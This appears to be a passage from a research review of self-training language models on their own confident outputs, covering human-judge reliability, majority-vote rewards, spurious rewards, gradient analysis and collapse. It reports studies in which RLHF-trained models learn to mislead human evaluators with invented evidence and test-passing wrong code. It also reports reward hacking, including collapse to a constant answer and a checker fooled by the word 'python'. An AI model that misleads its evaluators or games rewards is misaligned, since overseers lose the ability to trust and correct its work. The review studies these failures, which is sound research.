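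The 200 labels add outside information, but the verifier starts as a copy of the generator and may share its errors. It also learns to accept faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, because the program marked such solutions "true".

### How often people agree

All of these methods assume that people's judgements are right. Anyone can check a judgement about a sum or a date against a reference, but open-ended outputs often have no reference. For those, researchers measure how often people agree with each other.

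Human agreement seems to vary widely between papers. In *TaP* (2025), two people comparing the same responses agreed nearly 80% of the time, above the 60% to 75% that the paper cites for comparison. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people choosing among four labels all agreed on 39% of the samples, compared with the 6% expected from random guessing. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five judges agreed on about 25% of items.

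Much of the difference comes from the number of judges who have to agree. If each judge independently gives the most common label with probability q, all five give it with probability q⁵. For a rate of 25%, q is about 0.76. The same calculation for *SocialArena*'s three judges gives 0.73. These values are rough because real items vary in difficulty, but they suggest that a single judge gives a different label about a quarter of the time.

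Much of the disagreement between human judges is about close cases. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five people compare 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, agreement averaged 0.68 on a similar scale. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also found that people often disagree about which of two responses to an open-ended request is better, and that votes on some pairs split almost evenly.

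People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The paper then tested models only on pairs where people had called one response much better, because slight preferences were too unstable. A project that selects pseudo-labels could also check them only against clear preferences, but the check would cover fewer examples.

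Agreement is higher when people judge correctness instead of preference. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native speakers of Persian judged what six models wrote about idioms and proverbs, and agreed on 83.5% to 94% of the outputs. The paper suggests that stronger models make more plausible errors, which are harder to judge. Its figures only partly fit this, because agreement was highest for a model that often invented expressions but second highest for GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models. Once corrected for chance, agreement was highest for GPT-4.1 and lowest for the model that often invented expressions.

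Two people can agree on a wrong answer because they share a misconception, just as ten samples from a model can agree on a wrong answer. Only a comparison with gold labels shows how often the agreed answer is right.

### Readers who trust length and fluency

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared human judgement with model confidence. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC of these estimates and of the model's confidence, which was the probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for short answers.

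| Model and questions | Readers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.592 | 0.781 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. For the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, which probably made the models' scores look better than they would on ordinary questions. But the readers' scores were also low in absolute terms.

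In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Readers responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates of whether answers were correct became better calibrated and ranked the answers better. These estimates add no information for selecting pseudo-labels, because the readers are then passing on the model's own confidence score.

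These participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, so the results are weak evidence about specialists. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people with some relevant background. High school graduates judged whether a model had correctly answered difficult maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were correct, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper.

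| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Purity of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 55% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 58% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 59% |

Showing people an argument for the answer made them accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Showing arguments on both sides was the only addition that clearly made them accept fewer wrong answers. Each row is based on about 200 judgements from 25 people, so the smaller differences may be noise. Even in the best case, human selection raised purity only from 50% to 59%.

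### Models trained to win approval

A model that trains on whatever people approve may learn to be convincing instead of correct. Wen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward usually comes from a model that imitates human judgements. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people in a pilot study had checked them.

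After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but correctness barely improved. They also approved many more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

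In the first of these experiments, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not being careless.

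Asking more people would not necessarily help. If five evaluators each independently accept a wrong answer with probability 0.41, the majority accepts it 33% of the time. If that probability is 0.65, the majority accepts it 76% of the time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems with the training. The program cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

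Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using complete passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the shortened passages. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut off before the end.

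Chandna and colleagues' work leaves little reason to expect effects this large from ordinary RLHF. It does not overturn Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

### Measuring the judges

A reviewer's stated confidence in an answer, such as 95%, needs checking like any other confidence score. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were, and more of them were 100% confident in wrong answers after the model was trained on the question-answering task. The payment scheme discouraged confidence ratings of 50%, so the figures aren't true probabilities, but they show that a reviewer's certainty can rise while accuracy falls.

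For an audit, two rates matter: the share of wrong labels that the auditors reject (d) and the share of correct labels that they reject by mistake (f). If they reject a share r of all the labels in the audit, then

error rate = (r − f) / (d − f)

Suppose auditors reject 12 of 300 labels, so r is 4%, and they reject 1% of correct labels, so f is 1%. If they accept 41% of wrong labels, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did before training, d is 0.59 and the estimated error rate is 5.2%. If they accept 65%, the estimate rises to 8.8%. Even if f is zero, an audit of 300 labels with no rejections only puts the error rate below 1.7% in the first case and 2.8% in the second, compared with 1% if auditors caught every wrong label.

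Whoever runs the audit can estimate d and f by mixing in outputs known to be correct or incorrect. With 100 known errors, the estimate of d is accurate to within about ten percentage points. These errors should come from the current model, because auditors who catch most of one version's mistakes may miss most of the next version's. Nobody can supply gold labels for essays and advice, so d and f can't be measured there, and the only available figure is agreement between people.

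## What training on confident outputs gains, and when wrong labels cancel

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported an early large test of self-training on written reasoning, using agreement to choose the solutions. Google's PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, wrote 32 solutions to each training question. Huang and colleagues kept every solution that reached the majority answer and fine-tuned the model on those. The only human-written solutions were a few worked examples in the prompt.

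| Test set | One answer, before | One answer, after | Majority vote, before | Majority vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

After training, a single answer on GSM8K was almost as accurate as a majority vote had been before. Majority voting also became more accurate, so the model had done more than learn to give its old majority answer on the first try.

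The method has no confidence threshold, but questions with less agreement still count for less because they contribute fewer solutions to the training set. Suppose all 32 solutions agree on each of 100 questions, and only 8 agree on each of another 100. If the majority answer is right for all of the first hundred questions and wrong for half of the second hundred, 25% of the questions have a wrong pseudo-label, but only 10% of the training solutions do (400 of 4,000). Huang and colleagues (2022) plotted agreement against accuracy for the GSM8K training questions. Accuracy rose with agreement, closely enough that they called agreement well calibrated, and wrong majority answers tended to have fewer solutions behind them.

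Most of the gain depended on including the model's reasoning in the training data. Single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose to 73.5% with the reasoning included, but only to 61.6% when the model trained on final answers alone. Training on questions that the model had invented gave 66.2%.

### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. For each question, the method draws 64 samples from the model and takes the majority answer as the pseudo-label. It then trains on 32 of the samples, with a reward of 1 for those that match the label and 0 for the rest. The labels change as the model changes, and the training questions are the test questions without their answers, which is why the method is called test-time reinforcement learning.

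| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 40.8% → 51.0% | – |

The improvement on AIME 2024 is surprising because only 37% of the pseudo-labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct at the start. But Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were correct. For example, the right answer to the problem about the sum of the primes below 20 is 77. Suppose ten samples include three answers of 75, one of 77 and six other answers, all different. The majority answer, 75, is wrong, but the six other answers are also wrong and correctly get a reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

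A high share of correct rewards, such as that 92%, can't by itself explain why training works. In the example, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, and the one correct sample gets a reward of 0. Giving all ten samples a reward of 0 would make nine of the ten rewards correct, but the model would learn nothing from them.

Some of the gain may also have little to do with mathematics. In another experiment, Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Before training, it scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 36.3% on the middle level. After training, it scored 71.2% on the easiest level, and its average solution there shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing for a reason other than weak mathematics, such as rambling until it hits the length limit.

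Later methods add uncertainty estimates or filters to this scheme, but according to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most still rely on how often an answer appears.

### Scoring the reasoning as well

Agreement on the final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. Even a model trained with gold labels can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on science questions and rewarded only correct answers. It then answered 87.4% of the test questions correctly, but another model judged only 73.6% of its reasoning to be correct. For instance, it correctly chose 0°C as the freezing point of water while stating that 32°F is the boiling point.

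Their method, CORE-PO, uses P(True) twice, once for the reasoning and once for the answer given that reasoning, and multiplies the two. It then trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares two outputs for the same prompt:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the preferred output − gain of the rejected output))

An output's gain is its log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. In CORE-PO, the preferred output is the one with the higher confidence score.

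The table compares it with preference training on agreement alone. The figures are accuracies with greedy decoding.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Agreement | CORE-PO | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Agreement | CORE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.5% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 89.1% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA | 32.4% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 30.6% | 34.3% | 37.5% |
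| MATH, hardest level | 22.6% | 25.1% | 24.6% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 49.6% |

CORE-PO did better in six of the eight comparisons, usually by one or two points. The advantage was larger on the two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, where a model can easily choose the right option through faulty reasoning. On a number puzzle that neither method used in training, Llama's accuracy rose from 7.2% to 8.3% with agreement and to 18.8% with CORE-PO. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident P(True) could still reinforce wrong reasoning.

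### A model that got worse

In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, Kulkarni (2025) tried to repeat the approach of Huang and colleagues (2022) with a model of only three billion parameters. The task was to read attributes such as a suitcase's pattern or lock from product photographs. The model first trained on 627 labels from a larger model. It then sampled seven answers to each question about 5,000 unlabelled product listings, and kept an answer as the label when more than half of the seven agreed.

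Fine-tuning on the samples that gave the majority answer cut accuracy from 75.1% to 66.5%. DPO with the same selection rule raised it to 85.7%. The amount of unlabelled data had opposite effects on the two methods:

| Unlabelled listings | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| 3,000 | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| 5,000 | 66% | 85.7% |

With 1,000 listings, fine-tuning did help. Kulkarni suggests that a small model writes very similar solutions, so training it on them concentrates its probability on a few tokens and reinforces its early mistakes.

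It may also matter that DPO needs a rejected output, so it learns nothing from questions on which all seven samples agree. Fine-tuning gives those questions the most weight, although the model already answers them consistently. The need for a rejected output may also explain why raising the threshold above 0.5 didn't help DPO. With seven samples, a threshold of 0.8 leaves DPO only the questions on which exactly six agree. DPO's accuracy was 83.0% at a threshold of 0.3, 85.7% at 0.5, 83.1% at 0.7 and 82.5% at 0.8.

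Highly accurate pseudo-labels don't guarantee a gain either. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, He, Liu and Sanchez (2026) selected solutions by semantic entropy on four sets of maths problems, and between 91% and 100% of the selected answers were correct. They put the solutions in the prompt as examples and did no training. Accuracy rose by two points on one set and one point on another, stayed at 100% on a third and fell slightly on the fourth. Some of the examples were probably irrelevant to the questions they accompanied.

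### Rewarding certainty

A program can also skip the pseudo-label and use a score from the token probabilities as the reward. Zhao and colleagues did this with self-certainty, which measures how far those probabilities are from being equal, in a method called INTUITOR. Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded low entropy instead. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, collected Zhao and colleagues' results, which average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500:

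| Model | Before | Gold labels | INTUITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.9% | 73.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.3% | 83.8% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 49.7% | 54.2% | 54.1% |

Certainty did about as well as gold labels here, which is odd because it is a poor way to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Part of the reason may be that the model could already solve many of the problems and learned to present its answers properly. That is a more likely explanation for the rise from 4.6% to 62.1% in the first row than the model learning that much mathematics.

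### Gains from random rewards

The most serious objection to these results is that some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matches the gold label | 29.1 |
| Matches the majority answer | 27.1 |
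| Matches a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Assigned at random | 21.4 |
| Puts the answer in the expected format | 13.8 |

On this model and test, majority labels added only 5.7 points more than random rewards. Without the random-reward result, the 27.1-point gain from majority labels would have looked like strong evidence for training on agreement.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe three competing explanations:

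- **Clipping.** The training algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this limit favours behaviour that is already common, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code, even when the rewards are random.
- **Contamination.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It had apparently seen many of the problems in training. On a set of new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
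- **Model strength.** Another group found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to explain them.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the second explanation, tracing the gains to memorized answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The earliest versions barely improved under any reward, while some later ones reached high accuracy with random rewards. The effect evidently depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

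A weak starting prompt can also inflate the gains. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to prompt format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind the random-reward experiments, reports that one odd prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given worked examples in its prompt.

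These findings suggest four controls: training the same model on random rewards, repeating the experiment on other model families, testing on problems newer than the model, and giving the untrained model a good prompt. The results above pass some of them. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Majority labels, by contrast, raised Llama-3.1-8B by 15.1 points on MATH-500, and INTUITOR gave OLMo almost the same gain as gold labels. The large gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 are much weaker evidence, because that model may have been trained on both benchmarks.

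### Why one wrong label has little effect

If training on majority answers teaches models something, it does so even though many of those answers are wrong. The argument for selecting labels by confidence depends on the assumption that the errors left after selection do not push training in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues tested that assumption directly.

They measured gradients. A prompt's gradient has one number for every parameter of the model, and together these numbers give the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the reward on that prompt. Training adds up the gradients for a batch of prompts and updates the parameters once, so the whole batch affects how the model's output on each prompt changes.

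Wilson and colleagues moved a small Qwen model a short step along one prompt's gradient, then along another prompt's. The first prompt's own gradient changed the model's output on that prompt less than twice as much as the other gradient did. In batches of 64 or 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output for two Qwen models. For a Llama model with a batch of 64, it accounted for 0.83%.

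These percentages understate the effect because the measure grows with the square of the step. In the experiment, a step ten times as long produced about a hundred times as much change. A share of 0.38% is therefore about 6% on a linear scale. The other prompts still have most of the influence. In one batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, and for 82% of those the batch update still made correct answers more likely.

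### How errors add up

The outcome therefore depends on what the errors in a batch add up to. Let e₁ to e_B be the errors from B prompts, each the difference between the gradient with the pseudo-label and the gradient with the gold label. The squared length of their sum is

|e₁ + … + e_B|² = sum of |eᵢ|² + sum of eᵢ · eⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j

For arrows of length 1, the product eᵢ · eⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With 40 such errors, the first sum is 40 and the second has 40 × 39 = 1,560 terms. If the errors are unrelated, those terms cancel on average and the total length is √40, or about 6. If the errors all point the same way, every term is 1 and the total length is √(40 + 1,560) = 40.

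Real gradients fall between these extremes. If the average cosine between two of them is ρ, the length of the sum is

√(B × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ))

Even a small ρ matters in a large batch. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, every gradient and error has length 1, and gold gradients have an average cosine of 0.02. The table shows the length of the combined error as a fraction of the length of the combined gold signal.

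| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors | Errors with an average cosine of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Unrelated errors shrink relative to the gold signal as the batch grows, because they grow with the square root of the batch size while the signal grows almost in proportion to it. Errors that share a direction level off at 0.40, so a larger batch can't remove them.

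For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between gold gradients on prompts where the majority was right, and 0.007 on prompts where it was wrong. The average cosine for the errors of majority voting was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards.

### Five models, and two ways to be wrong

Wilson and colleagues then compared whole updates. They split the prompts into two halves and calculated the cosine between the gold update on one half and the majority-vote update on the other. Even two gold updates don't match perfectly across halves, because each prompt adds its own noise, so the agreement between those is the ceiling. The last column removes the noise:

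corrected cosine = (majority vs gold) / √((gold vs gold) × (majority vs majority))

| Model | Gold vs gold | Majority vs gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
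| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

On all five models, the update from majority-vote labels pointed in the same direction as the update from gold labels, within the margin of error. (An estimate of the cosine between two updates can exceed 1, although the true cosine can't.) Updates from random rewards did not point in that direction, which also helps answer the objection that any reward would work.

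The comparison leaves out prompts on which every sample got the same gold reward, because gold labels then give no gradient. The model never answers some of these prompts correctly, so majority voting can only reward wrong answers on them. When Wilson and colleagues put the omitted prompts back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine barely changed, at 0.985, but the part of the update that pointed away from gold grew from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's length. That part could matter more in a pool with many questions that are too hard for the model.

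To separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the gold rewards, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
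| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The middle column follows from algebra. If each reward r is flipped with probability ε, its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε) × r + ε. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the samples for each prompt, which removes the constant ε and leaves the gold update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. When ε is 30%, the expected update is 40% as long as the gold update but points the same way. With the length rule, the same number of errors turns the update slightly away from gold.

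A smaller useful update still hurts performance. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, so an unchanged average direction doesn't guarantee successful training.

### Gold labels still end ahead

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with majority labels and once with gold labels. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by similar amounts, 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with gold. The accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels, but to 84.5% with gold. Majority labels mainly made the model give its most common answer more reliably, while gold labels did more to correct that answer.

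Training with majority labels did correct some answers, though. Of 66 difficult test problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps. None of these problems was deliberately included in the training set, so the correction must have come mainly from learning on other problems.

Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not clearly close the gap with gold, so noise within each batch is probably not the cause. Small errors may instead build up over time. The errors of majority voting had an average cosine of 0.03 between steps, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients and 0.001 for random rewards, which is enough for them to accumulate slightly faster than unrelated errors. The training comparison covers one model and a short run, so it is weak evidence about what happens over thousands of steps.

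### Errors that do not cancel

Errors add up when many prompts lead the model into the same mistake. If a model always gives February 29 days, every calendar problem in the batch pushes its weights in the same direction. The same happens when a classifier labels foxes as cats, or when a model repeats a common misconception. The experiments by Wilson and colleagues used maths problems, where wrong answers tend to be specific to one question, so wrong labels may cancel much less in medicine or history.

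A reward that favours one style of response has a similar effect. INTUITOR had a corrected cosine of 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which rose to 0.97 after Wilson and colleagues removed the influence of length. On the two Llama models, it was only 0.76 and 0.79 even after they removed the influence of length.

Training repeatedly on the same questions can also make unrelated errors persist, because a wrong label that returns in every round pushes the model in the same direction each time. Zuo and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 for 80 rounds. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal outweighs the prompt-specific part only in batches of more than about 40 to 65 prompts, so their explanation may not account for the AIME result.

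Old labels are a further risk. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled the answers at step 20 with the original model's majority votes, the labels were almost as accurate as current ones (33% correct against 35%) but produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for current labels. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment with fixed labels, in which researchers replaced gold labels with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the labels lowered the average score on five maths tests by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

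The worst errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker accepted wrong arithmetic answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker.

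## How confidence and correctness come apart during training

A confidence score describes one version of a model, and training changes the model. Selecting labels over several rounds therefore depends on the fourth premise of the argument for selection, that confidence remains linked to correctness after training. Agreement among sampled answers is a hard test of this premise because methods such as TTRL reward agreement directly.

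### What a reward does to agreement

Take a question to which a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. With enough samples, the particular wrong answer wins the vote. Each round of training then goes like this:

1. Samples with the winning answer get a reward of 1, and all others, including the correct ones, get 0.
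2. The update makes the winning answer more likely and the other answers less likely.
3. The next samples contain the winning answer more often, so it wins by a larger margin.

Suppose each round doubles the odds of the winning answer, meaning its probability divided by the probability of all other answers together.

| Rounds of training | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
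| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 4 | 91% | 5% |

With a threshold of 0.8, this label is rejected at the start and accepted after three rounds, although it is still wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop and adds that the model becomes harder to correct once it has converged on a wrong answer. In the example, ten samples almost always include the right answer at the start, but after four rounds they do not include it 60% of the time.

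Training on majority answers reinforces both correct and incorrect ones, so accuracy may rise while agreement becomes useless as a confidence score. Suppose the agreement among a model's samples is 0.9 on each of 100 questions, and 90 of the majority answers are right. On each of another 100 questions the agreement is 0.5, and 50 of the majority answers are right. Training then raises the agreement to 1 on all 200 questions without changing any majority answer, so agreement no longer distinguishes the two groups.

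| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.8 | 50% | 100% |
| Purity at a threshold of 0.8 | 90% | 70% |

A single answer becomes more accurate here, because the model now gives its majority answer every time. But agreement no longer helps identify which 60 of the 200 answers are wrong.

### One answer to every question

If the reward is 1 for matching the majority answer, the average reward on a question equals the agreement among samples. It is highest when all samples match, so a model that answers "1" to every problem earns as much as one that solves every problem. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that giving the same response to every prompt is an optimal strategy under this reward. Training may produce this strategy if it is easier to learn than mathematics.

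They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, drawing 32 samples per problem and rewarding the majority answer. They trained the model separately on three sets of maths problems and measured its accuracy on competition problems outside those sets. When the model trained on MATH or old AIME problems, its peak accuracy matched that of training with gold labels. When it trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its peak was about 75% of the final accuracy with gold labels. In all three cases, the peak was roughly double the starting model's accuracy. This model also improves with random rewards, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how good the majority labels were.

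On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while accuracy from training with gold labels kept improving slowly. The reward and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, both jumped just as accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text and a final answer of 1. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

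The decline began well before the model had finished its first pass through DAPO, which takes nearly 1,100 steps at 16 problems per step. It therefore can't have come from repeating the same wrong labels on the same questions. The habit of giving one answer must have spread between questions. This makes sense because training on "answer 1" pushes the model in the same direction on every problem, so the errors add up across a batch instead of cancelling.

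The text before the final answer was close to random, so the model's average token probability was presumably low even though agreement was near its maximum. Someone tracking both scores would have noticed the conflict.

Collapse seems to happen sooner on harder problems. On MATH, Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar decline only after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH. They suggest that when problems are hard, it is easier for a model to drop what it learned in pretraining and optimize only for consistency. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

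The model did not collapse when trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. It settled on a single response to nearly every question, but accuracy stayed high, so the responses must have differed between questions. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that the small number of questions prevented collapse. Once all samples for a question agree, they get the same reward and the question no longer changes the model. With only 30 questions, training soon runs out of questions that can change the model, whereas a large set keeps supplying new ones on which the samples still disagree.

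### When almost every label is wrong

Training on a small set of questions does not prevent accuracy from falling if the majority answers are wrong at the start. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, where its starting accuracy was 0.8%. Almost none of the pseudo-labels were correct at any point in training. Agreement still rose to nearly 1, while accuracy eventually fell to zero.

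Accuracy could fall by less than one point, so the rise in agreement is more informative. At the end of training, a threshold of 0.95 would have accepted nearly every label, though nearly all of them were wrong. Training made these wrong labels look certain, and drawing more samples can't remove this part of the majority error.

Wang and colleagues also compared four methods on five small models and six sets of questions, which gives 30 runs per method. They marked the runs that collapsed before the end:

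| Source of the reward or label | Collapsed runs out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Low entropy of the token probabilities | 11 |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 3 |
| Agreement across different versions of a question | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues' own method | 2 |

Rewarding low entropy was the riskiest method, because a model can lower its entropy on any text, whereas agreement at least requires the final answers to match. All four methods collapsed on AIME 2025 with the two models that started below 1% accuracy.

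The count leaves out some runs that lost accuracy but weren't marked as collapsed. On a set of 1,351 maths questions from MMLU-Pro, majority voting lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak, because someone without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop. Studies that report peak accuracy can make the same methods look much safer.

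### Confidence over repeated rounds

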